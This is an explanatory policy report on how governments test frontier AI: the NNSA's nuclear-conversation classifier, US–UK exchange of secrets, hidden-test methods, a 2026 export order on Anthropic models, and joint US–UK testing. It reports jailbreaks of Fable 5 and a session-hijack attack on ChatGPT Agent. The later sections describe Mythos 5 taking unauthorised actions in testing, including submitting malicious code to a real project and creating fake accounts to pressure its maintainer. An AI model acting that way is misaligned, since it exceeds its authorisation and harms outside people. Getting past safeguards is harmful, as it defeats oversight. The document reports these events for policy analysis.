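The Energy Department has a supporting role on biological and chemical weapons. Its web page *AI* says that the NNSA leads the government's nuclear and radiological testing of frontier models, while the department "coordinates" on chemical, biological and other threats. The laboratories' specialists contribute to CAISI's biological and chemical tests through TRAINS. A foreign institute that wants to compare biology tests can therefore go to CAISI, but for nuclear tests it would have to deal with the NNSA, a weapons agency.

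### The classifier for nuclear conversations

In 2025, after a year of testing, the NNSA and Anthropic produced a classifier that Anthropic could use outside the secure room. The classifier is a program that separates worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about nuclear power, medicine or policy, much as a spam filter sorts email.

The NNSA couldn't share its secrets with Anthropic, and Anthropic couldn't share its users' conversations with the NNSA. By Anthropic's account, the NNSA therefore wrote a list of warning signs at a classification level that the company's staff were allowed to see, and Anthropic built the classifier from that list. To test the classifier without real conversations, Anthropic used example prompts from the NNSA to generate artificial ones, more than 300 in all according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI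 talk*. The NNSA checked whether the classifier had labelled these correctly, Anthropic made changes, and they repeated the process.

In this test the classifier caught 94.8% of the concerning prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were right. All the errors were misses, which made up 3.8% of the whole test and 5.2% of the concerning prompts, so about 73% of the prompts must have been concerning (0.038 ÷ 0.052). If there were 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless. A classifier that wrongly flags 3% of harmless conversations would still have about a 9% chance of flagging none of the 80.

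This matters because real conversations have the opposite mix. If ten out of 100,000 conversations about nuclear subjects were concerning, a classifier with a 1% false alarm rate would flag about a thousand harmless conversations along with nine or ten bad ones. Anthropic did run into false alarms once it began using the classifier on a share of Claude's traffic. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, the classifier flagged conversations that were only about the news. A second system, which reviews flagged conversations in groups, classified them as harmless. The classifier also caught some of Anthropic's testers, who hadn't known it was running. Anthropic reports no error rate for real traffic.

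Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, who has a background in nuclear safety, calls the whole effort security theatre. She argues that the classifier is moot if Claude never saw nuclear secrets in training. She has a point, because the accuracy figures are no evidence that Claude knows anything dangerous. But Phillips never saw nuclear secrets either, and the government found his design worrying enough to classify. The classifier could also help spot people who are trying to build a weapon, even if the model gives them bad advice.

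The list of warning signs may matter more than the classifier for work with other countries, because it contains weapons expertise in a form the NNSA can already share outside government. Anthropic planned to share the approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and the NNSA could presumably give a similar list to an allied government.

### Sharing with Britain under the 1958 agreement

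Sharing the actual test questions is much harder. The U.S. Code forbids exchanges of Restricted Data with other countries except under one section of the Atomic Energy Act. That section permits four kinds of exchange, each of which needs the President's authority and a formal agreement with the other country.

| Data that the United States may share | Who may receive it |
|---|---|
| Civilian nuclear data, but nothing on weapon design | Any country with a suitable agreement |
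| Data needed for defence plans, for training, for judging potential enemies' nuclear capabilities, or for delivery systems | Countries that contribute substantially to mutual defence |
| Weapon design data that the recipient needs to improve its own weapons | Countries that contribute in the same way and have made "substantial progress" in developing atomic weapons |
| Data needed to account for weapons and their materials, verify a treaty, or set standards for classifying nuclear data | Any country, if the exchange serves the security of both |

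None of these categories mentions AI. The third doesn't fit, because testing chatbots does not improve the recipient's warheads. The second is closer, though it was written to address threats from enemy states rather than individual terrorists.

The US–UK Mutual Defence Agreement of 1958 largely solves this problem for Britain. The Department of Energy's *The U.S.-U.K. Mutual Defense Agreement* (2024) calls it the most comprehensive US agreement of its kind with any country. It covers atomic weapons, naval reactors and "nuclear threat reduction", which includes keeping nuclear materials from non-state groups and countering terrorism that involves weapons of mass destruction. The two governments have amended it ten times. In 2024 they removed a clause under which the part on physical transfers expired every ten years, so the whole agreement is now permanent.

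The amended text, in the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Cooperation on the Uses of Atomic Energy for Mutual Defense Purposes*, also records that both governments interpret its permitted purposes as including support for nuclear threat reduction. Testing whether a chatbot could help a terrorist build a bomb fits that description.

Suppose that Livermore has written 200 questions and wants British experts to use them on a new model. The two governments would first have to agree that sharing the questions was necessary for one of the permitted purposes. The NNSA would have to approve them internally and determine that the exchange posed no unreasonable risk. It would probably then send them to the Atomic Weapons Establishment, Britain's warhead laboratory, since Los Alamos National Laboratory says the current scientific exchange is mainly between it and the three American weapons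 laboratories. Cleared British staff could run the test and send back the results.

The agreement bars Britain from showing the material to unauthorised people or passing it to a third country without American consent. The United States can also specify which categories of people in Britain may see it. AISI's civilian staff would see the questions only if the United States allowed it, and the model's developer probably wouldn't see them. Canada, Australia and New Zealand belong to the same intelligence partnership as Britain, but they have no nuclear weapons and so can't receive design data under the third category.

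There is no public record of either government using the agreement to test AI models, but this is fairly weak evidence that neither has, since nearly everything done under the agreement is secret. The people involved already meet. In September 2025 the Nuclear Forensics User Group, a long-standing collaboration between American and British specialists who trace the origin of nuclear material, held its annual meeting in Britain. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA, 2025) reported that its counterterrorism and counterproliferation office led the American delegation. Wendin Smith, the NNSA official who vouched for the agency's testing of Claude in 2024, was then in charge of that field. Adding AI to the agenda would not require a new treaty.

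The two governments have a separate technology agreement, the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding*, which covers AI and civil nuclear energy. It would suit unclassified work, but a general memorandum can't authorise the exchange of Restricted Data.

Even the 1958 agreement doesn't guarantee a steady flow of secrets. According to a 1980s British memo cited in *The Shifting Dynamics of UK-US Nuclear Weapons Cooperation* (2024), the United States "withdrew support from all but basic technology matters" between 1963 and 1971, when Britain had stopped testing its own weapons. British officials concluded that they had to keep contributing to the exchange. The article argues that politics now sustains the relationship more than technical merit does. Either way, Britain is well placed on AI, because AISI has more experience testing frontier models than almost any other government body.

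### Working with rivals

American weapons scientists have also worked with the Soviet Union, Russia and China, without an alliance to rely on. In each case they found a task that both sides wanted done and that didn't require either side to reveal how its weapons worked.

The first was the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union had signed a treaty limiting underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but the United States had not ratified it, largely because its officials doubted they could measure Soviet explosions accurately from far away. So in August 1988 Soviet scientists went to Nevada to measure an American explosion, and in September American scientists went to Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, to measure a Soviet one.

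The Americans preferred to measure the size of an explosion with a cable buried close to the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable as it spread, and the speed of the crushing showed how large the explosion was. A cable that close might also pick up signals that revealed something about the bomb's design. A protocol agreed in 1990 therefore let the host country fit equipment to block those signals while still giving the visitors the measurement they needed.

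The experiment was possible because both governments wanted the treaty and each opened its test site in return for access to the other's. It ended because it had achieved its purpose, and the treaty came into force in December 1990.

Some of the scientists who had met through the experiment kept in touch after the Soviet Union collapsed. The directors of the American and Russian weapons laboratories visited one another in early 1992, and their staff began joint experiments in basic physics. From 1994 the laboratories also worked to secure Russia's plutonium and highly enriched uranium with better locks, sensors and inventories. Russian institutes were desperately short of money, American officials feared theft, and Congress was willing to pay. The laboratories could also contract directly with each other, which was quicker than waiting for their governments to negotiate every detail.

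That year Congress added the fourth category in the table above, which permits some exchanges with countries that aren't allies. It covers control of weapons material, a military counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency's checks on civilian material.

The Russian programme faded as Russia became richer and less willing to let foreigners into its nuclear sites. An agreement that had protected much of the work expired in 2013. After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, the United States cut back contacts between the laboratories, and Russia then turned down most further American help with nuclear security.

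The exchanges with China were shorter. In the mid-1990s American and Chinese laboratories began working together on protecting nuclear material and verifying arms control, and in 1998 they demonstrated a joint system in Beijing. The programme collapsed the next year, after a congressional committee led by Representative Christopher Cox accused China of stealing American warhead designs and Los Alamos dismissed one of its scientists, Wen Ho Lee, amid suspicions of espionage. Prosecutors indicted Lee on 59 counts of mishandling secrets but never charged him with espionage. In 2000 he pleaded guilty to one count, and the judge apologised for how the government had held him before trial.

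The committee's central accusation was theft, not a failure of the joint work on locks and inventories. But that work depended on Congress believing that contact with Chinese weapons scientists was safe, and after 1999 few members would defend it. An AI programme with China would be at least as vulnerable. One espionage case could end it, even one unrelated to AI.

It would also have less law to rely on. The U.S. Code reserves the second and third categories for countries that contribute to mutual defence, and the first excludes weapon design. That leaves the fourth for China or Russia, which would cover a test of AI models only if the test helped to verify a treaty or control weapons material. The current US–Chinese talks on AI have produced no treaty to verify. American and Chinese laboratories could still compare unclassified methods, such as ways to stop chatbots from helping terrorists,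 without exchanging Restricted Data.

### Can a laboratory share a test without its secrets?

Some researchers hope to avoid these legal limits by designing tests that a partner can run without learning what is in them.

*Hashmarks* (Bricman, 2023) proposes publishing a test's questions with scrambled versions of the correct answers. The test's author runs each correct answer through a hash function, which turns any text into a fixed-length string of characters and is practically impossible to reverse. To grade a model's answer, a tester runs it through the same function and checks whether the two strings match. The tester learns whether the model was right, but can't read the correct answer if the model was wrong.

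However, anyone can use the published string to check guesses. A measurement given to three significant figures, within a range of twenty powers of ten, has 900 × 20, or 18,000, possible values. With an ordinary hash function, a laptop could try them all in well under a second. With a deliberately slow function that took one second per guess, the search would take five hours. Bricman considers attacks of this kind, along with new ones that increasingly capable models make possible. Hashing works better for long, unpredictable answers, but those are hard to mark because a model can give the right answer in different words. The method also fails for nuclear weapons because the questions themselves are secret.

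Another approach also hides the questions. It uses a secure enclave, a protected area of a computer whose contents even the computer's owner can't read. The developer loads its model, the tester loads its questions, and the enclave issues a certificate proving that it ran only the code both sides had approved. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes a trial by OpenMined, a privacy technology group, with AISI and Anthropic. AISI supplied code to ask biology questions, Anthropic supplied the model, and the test took less than two hours once both were loaded. The trial was only a rehearsal, since the questions were already public and so was the model, GPT-2, an old and tiny system from OpenAI.

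*Double Blind Evals* (2026) describes a fuller version of the same idea, in which the tester receives only overall scores and the enclave is then shut down. A company that fears losing its weights to a foreign laboratory might agree to load them into such an enclave, and the laboratory wouldn't have to worry about its questions ending up in the company's training data.

But overall scores can leak answers too. Suppose a partner tests two versions of a model that differ in their answer to only one question. If the second version scores one point higher, its answer to that question is correct. A partner that can work out which answer changed, and can run the test as often as it likes, can learn the answers without seeing the answer key. A laboratory could limit the number of runs, or report only "low", "medium" or "high". Either would make this attack much harder, but would also make the results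 less useful to an honest partner.

Even a one-word test result can reveal too much. If the NNSA announced that an open-weight model had scored "high" on its nuclear test, anyone could download that model and would have good reason to trust its advice on bombs. Warning the developer privately carries a smaller risk of the same kind, and if the developer is Chinese, the warning would also reveal something about American nuclear knowledge to Chinese officials.

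The objection seems right for the most sensitive nuclear questions. The 1958 agreement between the United States and Britain already lets cleared people see the actual questions in a guarded building, so an enclave would mainly protect the developer's model. Countries without such an agreement would gain more from an enclave, but the Energy Department would have to trust a commercial chip to protect Restricted Data abroad. Its lawyers would also have to decide whether running a secret test abroad counts as communicating the secret if nobody there can read it. Neither step is likely soon. The laboratories don't need a foreign partner to test open-weight models, since they can download the models and test them in their own facilities.

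The case for shared tests is much stronger in biology and chemistry than for nuclear weapons. Some biology and chemistry test questions are dangerous to publish, but the Atomic Energy Act doesn't cover them, so a laboratory and a foreign institute could start with the less sensitive ones and see whether the enclave works.

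## The order to cut off foreign users of Anthropic's models

A shared test is useful to a foreign institute only if the institute has access to the model. In June 2026 the Commerce Department barred every foreign national, including allied officials and Anthropic's own foreign staff, from two of Anthropic's models. It issued the order in a single letter to the company and withdrew it eighteen days later in a second letter.

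### From release to withdrawal

On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, a programme that lets selected organisations use Anthropic's models to find and fix flaws in their own systems. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before release and approved it (Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026)).

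Glasswing had already caused friction. Anthropic had given an earlier model, Mythos Preview, to 200 institutions in 15 countries, according to Al Jazeera's *US export ban on Anthropic’s AI models further strains alliances* (2026). Financial News (2026) reported that officials began considering export controls after Anthropic took several days to name about 50 organisations it had added. The list included a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of ties to China. Wired identified the company as SK Telecom and reported that the White House had ordered Anthropic to revoke its access, according to Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier*. The Asia Business Daily's *Three Major Telecom Operators Deny Involvement in Anthropic AI Export Ban* reported that SK Telecom and the other big Korean carriers denied any connection with the affair.

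At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He told the company that it now needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either model, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026) reports that the company had 90 minutes to comply. That night Anthropic switched off both models for all customers, including Americans, but left its older models running.

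The company's technical staff then met officials almost every day. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes. The letter let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to organisations named in an annex and to their foreign employees, and let Anthropic's own foreign employees use the model again. On 30 June he lifted the remaining controls. In exchange, Anthropic promised to look for and deal with security risks, to work with the government on standards for releasing models, and to report malicious activity.

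| From | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | The general public, worldwide | A small number of Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | No customers | More than 100 American companies and federal agencies |
| 1 July | The general public, worldwide | The approved American organisations, while foreign partners waited |

Foreign partners still had to wait for Mythos 5 after the government dropped the licence requirement. Anthropic wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it was still coordinating with the government on expanding access to other partners, domestic and international. The government therefore still had a say in who received the model.

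Lutnick also reserved the right to bring the requirement back if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane, points out that his letter contains no criteria for that decision and no right to a hearing or an appeal.

### How one letter can stop an export

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the Commerce Department its main authority over exports of "dual-use" items, meaning civilian goods, software and technology that also have military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies the Act through the Export Administration Regulations. Most controls work through a public list. An exporter looks up its product and the destination, and applies for a licence if that combination needs one. The State, Defense and Energy departments review the applications.

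With an "is-informed" letter, BIS can bypass the list and privately tell one company that it now needs a licence for a named item. The requirement takes effect at once, and BIS doesn't have to publish a draft rule or invite comments. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that the department has used these letters fairly regularly for chips and chip-making equipment bound for China. The other departments don't have to agree either. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee in July that the Anthropic letter had not gone through interagency review and didn't need to.

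Lutnick's letter applied to foreigners inside the United States through the "deemed export" rule. Because people can carry technical knowledge abroad, the regulations treat the "release" of controlled technology or source code to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country. Under this rule, an engineer in Seattle who shows controlled drawings to a Canadian colleague there has exported them to Canada. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that permanent residents of the United States don't count as foreign.

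Under the letter, Anthropic needed a licence to serve a French nurse in Paris, a French student in Boston or a French researcher in its San Francisco office.

An online service can't easily follow such a rule. Anthropic may know a customer's email address, payment card and approximate location, but none of these proves citizenship. Blocking connections from abroad would have missed every foreigner living in the United States. Many requests also reach the model through other companies' software, so when a bank employee types a question, Anthropic sees only that it came from the bank's system. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised businesses to trace all such connections, including automated ones, because any of them might give a foreign employee access to a controlled model.

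Anthropic had no nationality check and only 90 minutes to build one. Even a check that caught 99.9% of foreigners would have let through ten thousand if ten million tried to log in, and each could have been a violation.

The second letter avoided most of this problem by approving whole organisations, including their foreign employees, so nobody had to sort a bank's staff by nationality. It also restored access for Anthropic's foreign staff after two weeks. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, had warned that a control on the model could shut out some of the researchers needed to repair it (Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

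### The reported danger

Reuters saw the first letter and reported that officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could obtain the models. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carried Bloomberg's account of the same letter, reported that Lutnick gave no basis for the restrictions. Both accounts can be true if he named a risk, as the law required, but gave no evidence for it.

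The immediate cause was a report from Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Amazon's researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and used it to identify software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. An administration official told Axios that the government had first tried to get Anthropic to pause the release. The official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its defences, perhaps within a few weeks.

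David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and accused Anthropic of putting its consumer product before safety. Export lawyer Dilyn Loveless gave the strongest argument for the order in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* (Loveless, 2026). If officials think a jailbreak could give foreigners dangerous hacking abilities, the cautious course is to stop access before settling the technical dispute, because an attacker who obtains working attack code in the meantime will still have it afterwards.

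Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published that night, the company wrote that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read code and fix the flaws in it. It argued that recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people over such a finding was disproportionate, and that the same standard would stop nearly every new model from any developer. No developer knows how to make a model that resists all jailbreaks.

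Anthropic later tested other models on the same material. All of them could produce the exploit demonstration in Amazon's report, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's less capable models, and Kimi K2.7, a freely available Chinese model. If this result is correct, the order kept very little from Chinese intelligence. Anthropic stood to benefit from the result, but it named the models, so others with access to the report could repeat the test. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position.

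The government has not published its own assessment. Kessler told the committee that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model", and pointed to CAISI as the part of the department that makes such assessments. But Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards from before and after the order and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Even if CAISI thought the safeguards were strong, it could still have worried about what would happen if they failed, but outsiders can't tell without its report.

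One piece of evidence for the government's position came from Britain. According to The Stack, the head of AISI's red team, which attacks models to find their weaknesses, said around the time of the release that its cyber specialists had made "substantial progress towards a universal jailbreak" of Fable 5. A universal jailbreak unlocks a range of forbidden abilities, so this was potentially much more serious than what Amazon had found. Officials didn't cite the British finding among their public reasons. Anthropic said on 12 June, and again on 30 June, that nobody had completed a universal jailbreak.

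Anthropic eventually trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also refuses harmless programming requests more often. It's hard to see why this fix required cutting off users worldwide, unless Anthropic had refused to make it, as Sacks claimed. A person close to the company told The Irish Times that the government provided no detailed concerns before issuing the order. Both accounts could be true if officials asked for a pause without explaining why. Four members of Congress, two from each party, put the question and eleven others to Lutnick in their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026).

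### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick cited two legal grounds. The first is a section of the 2018 Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power. The second is a regulation that lets BIS send an is-informed letter when there is an unacceptable risk of an item reaching military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

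Neither the regulation nor the Act clearly fits the order. The regulation concerns a short list of countries, but the letter also covered Canadians and Britons. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' hacking abilities gave the department some factual basis for its fears, but finds no precedent for using them to justify a worldwide licence requirement. The four members of Congress read the Act as requiring an interagency and public notice process before officials identify a technology as "emerging", and asked whether the department had followed it.

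The more basic legal problem is that Anthropic doesn't send its model to anyone. A user types a question, a computer in a data centre runs the model, and the answer comes back over the internet. Rozenshtein looks separately at the things the government might be trying to control:

- The model's weights are clearly technology, but they stay on Anthropic's servers. A control on them would affect the company's foreign employees and hardly any customers.
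- An answer containing attack code might count as technology if it is information necessary for making or using hacking tools that are themselves under control. This could justify blocking dangerous answers, but not help with a cover letter.
- Access to the running model is what the government actually cut off, and here its authority is weakest.

BIS itself has treated remote use of software as something other than an export. Mayer Brown cites three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which the industry has relied on and which are still on the bureau's website. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over foreigners' remote use of controlled technology. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that BIS doesn't have this power yet. The bill is weaker evidence than the opinions, since Congress sometimes passes laws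 to confirm powers an agency already claims.

The government's best reply is probably to point to distillation, in which a rival asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has complained that Chinese laboratories do this. If a rival can copy much of a model's ability through ordinary use, access does leak technology. The Harvard Law Review essay responds with a comparison to object code, the version of a program that computers run and people can't easily read. Skilled engineers can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from its object code, yet the regulations don't treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export. The comparison works less well for users abroad, because sending object code out of the country can still be an ordinary export.

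Rozenshtein, writing before the letter became public, thought the government had "at least a facially plausible" framework. The analysts who wrote after reading the letter were more doubtful. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. The government withdrew the controls a week later. Courts are often reluctant to rule on an order that is no longer in force, so the legal question may stay open until BIS sends another such letter.

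Companies can't safely ignore the threat in the meantime. According to S&P Global, Kessler reminded the committee that BIS could restrict the models of developers who don't take part in the nominally voluntary review under Executive Order 14409.

### Allies and foreign testers

Nothing on the public record shows that Washington warned any allied government before 12 June, and allies reacted as if it hadn't. Downing Street spent the weekend asking the White House to exempt Britain, but a single anonymous source close to President Trump told The Telegraph that there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. No ally received an exemption. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) noted that all the trusted partners approved on 26 June were American.

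Exempting all British citizens would have achieved little at first, because Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were British. But a few named institutions, such as AISI, would have been easy to exempt, because Anthropic knows who AISI's testers are.

Politicians in other allied countries took the order as a reason to depend less on American AI. France's prime minister, Sébastien Lecornu, announced that the civil service would use a tool built on models from the French company Mistral. "We cannot rely on the goodwill of certain partners," he said, as quoted in Bergen and Nussbaum's *Trump’s Anthropic crackdown sets off AI alarms for US allies*. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, warned against relying too heavily on certain models. Alexandra Geese, a German member of the European Parliament, said the order showed that Washington saw Europe "as an enemy". These politicians had wanted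 more home-grown AI before June, and the order gave them a much better argument for it. The order also undercut the administration's programme of exporting American AI, as Brookings' *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes* points out.

G7 leaders met in Évian, France, that week, and Amodei and other AI executives joined them. Governments there tried to negotiate a "trusted partners" scheme for access to the best models. But the talks with the executives didn't address the order and settled nothing, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI.

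The order also affected foreign testers. After weeks of negotiation, Anthropic had offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June, but the EU lost it within days. Anthropic released the next version, Mythos 5.1, in September, and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, did not have access to it either, according to a Bloomberg report cited in The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

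AISI's position is less clear. It had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before release. Axios reported that the order applied to foreign governments as well as companies and individuals, and there is no public sign that AISI received a licence. If it didn't, its foreign staff could not lawfully use either model for most of June. CAISI could test Anthropic's repaired safeguards during that time, but the British team that had come closest to a universal jailbreak presumably could not.

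### The slower alternative

Thirty-three governments founded the Wassenaar Arrangement in 1996 to control dangerous technology together. It followed a Cold War committee through which Western countries had kept technology from the Soviet bloc. It now has 42 members, including the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, most EU countries and Russia, but not China.

Members maintain two public lists, one of weapons and one of dual-use goods and technology. An entry often sets a threshold, such as the speed or precision above which a machine needs a licence. Governments propose changes, their experts argue over the wording for months, and a plenary meeting, normally in December, adopts the ones that every member accepts. The arrangement isn't a treaty. Each government writes the changes into its own law and decides for itself whether to grant a licence, though members tell one another about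 certain sales and refusals.

Export controls agreed between governments can be slow, as the closest precedent for controlling Mythos shows. In December 2013 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed to control software for running "intrusion software", meaning tools that get past a computer's defences. When the Commerce Department proposed an American version in May 2015, security researchers objected that the wording would also cover ordinary work, such as telling a foreign company about a flaw in its product. The department dropped the proposal and American officials renegotiated the control. In December 2017 members exempted the reporting of flaws and the response to cyber incidents. The American rule took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the original decision, whereas Mythos 5 had a successor in about three months.

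Agreement has become harder since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, because Russia can block any change. In September 2024 the United States therefore imposed its own controls on quantum computers and advanced chip-making equipment, and waived its licence requirement for many exports to countries that adopted equivalent controls.

The Export Control Reform Act generally treats unilateral controls as a step toward international ones. The section Lutnick relied on requires the Secretary of State to propose that the relevant international groups control newly identified emerging technologies. If a group hasn't added a technology to its controls within three years, American officials may decide whether to continue controlling it alone.

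Wassenaar's members could probably add model weights to their export control lists, but they would need a public threshold. The Biden administration set one in January 2025, when it controlled the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. The Trump administration dropped that rule in May 2025. A training threshold is easy to state but is a poor measure of whether a model can hack. A threshold based on hacking ability would be more relevant, but the members, including Russia, would have to agree on a test. Neither threshold would cover open-weight models, because the lists generally exempt technology that is already public.

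Remote access would be harder still to control. Members would have to agree that answering a foreigner's question can be a transfer of technology, which is unsettled even in American law, and then apply that rule to cloud companies in their own countries.

A smaller group following the 2024 pattern looks more realistic. Washington could promise not to cut off named institutions in countries that adopted matching rules, so that AISI or a British hospital network would keep its access while officials argued about a jailbreak. Most of these countries have no frontier developer to restrict, but in return they could stop their own companies from passing access on to the Chinese and Russian users Lutnick named in his letter.

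## US and British testing of the same models, and the dispute of September 2026

Britain had more to lose than most allies when Washington began restricting access to American models, because British and American testers had worked together for two years. On 1 April 2024 the US Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, and Britain's technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, signed a memorandum on testing advanced AI. Their institutes, each about five months old, were to develop tests together, exchange staff and carry out at least one joint exercise on a public model. The memorandum gave neither institute a right to see unreleased models, so each had to ask the developers for access.

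### The first joint tests

The first model the institutes tested together before release was an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which went on sale on 22 October 2024. They also tested OpenAI's o1 together before its release in December. Each developer gave them access for a limited period, and the institutes published a joint report a few weeks after each release.

Although the reports were joint, each institute ran its own tests. Both tested biology, hacking, and software and AI development, and compared each new model with older ones. For hacking, the US institute used 40 public challenges in which a model must break into a deliberately insecure program and find hidden text. The British institute used 47 challenges, 32 of them private, and graded them by the skill a human would need to solve them. The table gives the share of challenges each new model solved, with the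 best comparison model's share in brackets.

| Model | American set | British set, "apprentice" level |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | 32.5% (35%) | 36% (29%) |
| o1 | 45% (35%) | 36% (46%) |

On the American set, o1 solved every challenge that any comparison model had solved, plus three cryptography challenges that none of them had. On the British set, it scored ten points lower than an older model. A government with only one of these results would have misjudged how o1 compared with other models, or at least been too confident in its judgment. The sets were small, though, and ten points on the American set is only four challenges.

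The institutes also tested Sonnet's safeguards. The US institute tried publicly known jailbreaks, and the British institute added some of its own. Both got past the safeguards easily.

In 2025 the two institutes divided the work more clearly, at least at OpenAI. CAISI looked for security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. It found two flaws that an attacker could use, by also tricking the AI, to take over a user's session. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. AISI attacked the company's safeguards against biological misuse and sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses.

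Developers were also giving the testers access to much more than finished models. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that by September 2025 Anthropic had given government researchers models at several stages of development, versions it never released and internal security information. *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* (Whittaker) says that AISI's update that month highlighted this deep access and its partnership with the Americans. But neither institute automatically saw everything the other had. CAISI can take part in classified American tests, and AISI has no public right to see their results.

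### What AISI found in 2026

AISI's results on Anthropic's Mythos models show what the British testers could contribute. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, which AISI published in April 2026, reports that the model was the first to complete AISI's simulated 32-step attack on a company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a newer version of the model, tested a month later, completed the same attack in six of ten attempts and a second simulation, which no model had finished before, in three of ten.

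In July AISI had an accident while testing Mythos 5 and other models. It had switched off the developers' cyber safeguards and given the models internet access. Ticong reports that the models took 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, and that Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer, who refused to accept the code. AISI found no real-world harm but called the incident serious in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), and it has since tightened its security and monitoring.

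Anthropic acknowledged failures in both the security controls and the model's behaviour, and paused some outside cyber evaluations.

### Mythos 5.1 and the White House request

On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to AISI. The Financial Times reported this about a week later. According to The Next Web, the newspaper also found that comparable American organisations had received the model, and that this was the first time a developer had kept a major model from AISI before launch.

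Anthropic didn't explain why it had not submitted Mythos 5.1 to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). In its announcement, quoted in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026), the company said only that the model was available to a set of American organisations and that it was working with the US government to expand access. But AISI had tested Mythos 5, which had also gone to selected American organisations.

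The July incident is another possible explanation. *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* (Kobie, 2026) reported the end of Anthropic's pause on 1 September, the day Mythos 5.1 came out. AISI would presumably have been testing the model in the weeks before. The pause might therefore have kept Mythos 5.1 from AISI, but it doesn't explain why American testers got it.

Whatever the reason, the timing was bad for safety. Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs in Anthropic's own simulations, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5, but the British team that had seen Mythos 5 misbehave on the open internet couldn't check this improvement before the launch.

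AISI did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release that same week. OpenAI puts Astra in its "critical" category for cyber capability, so AISI still had access to some dangerous models.

On 24 September, Politico reported that ONCD, the White House cyber office, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from AISI until the US government had tested them. Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) described Politico's sources as a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official. The official told Politico that these were American companies and that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model".

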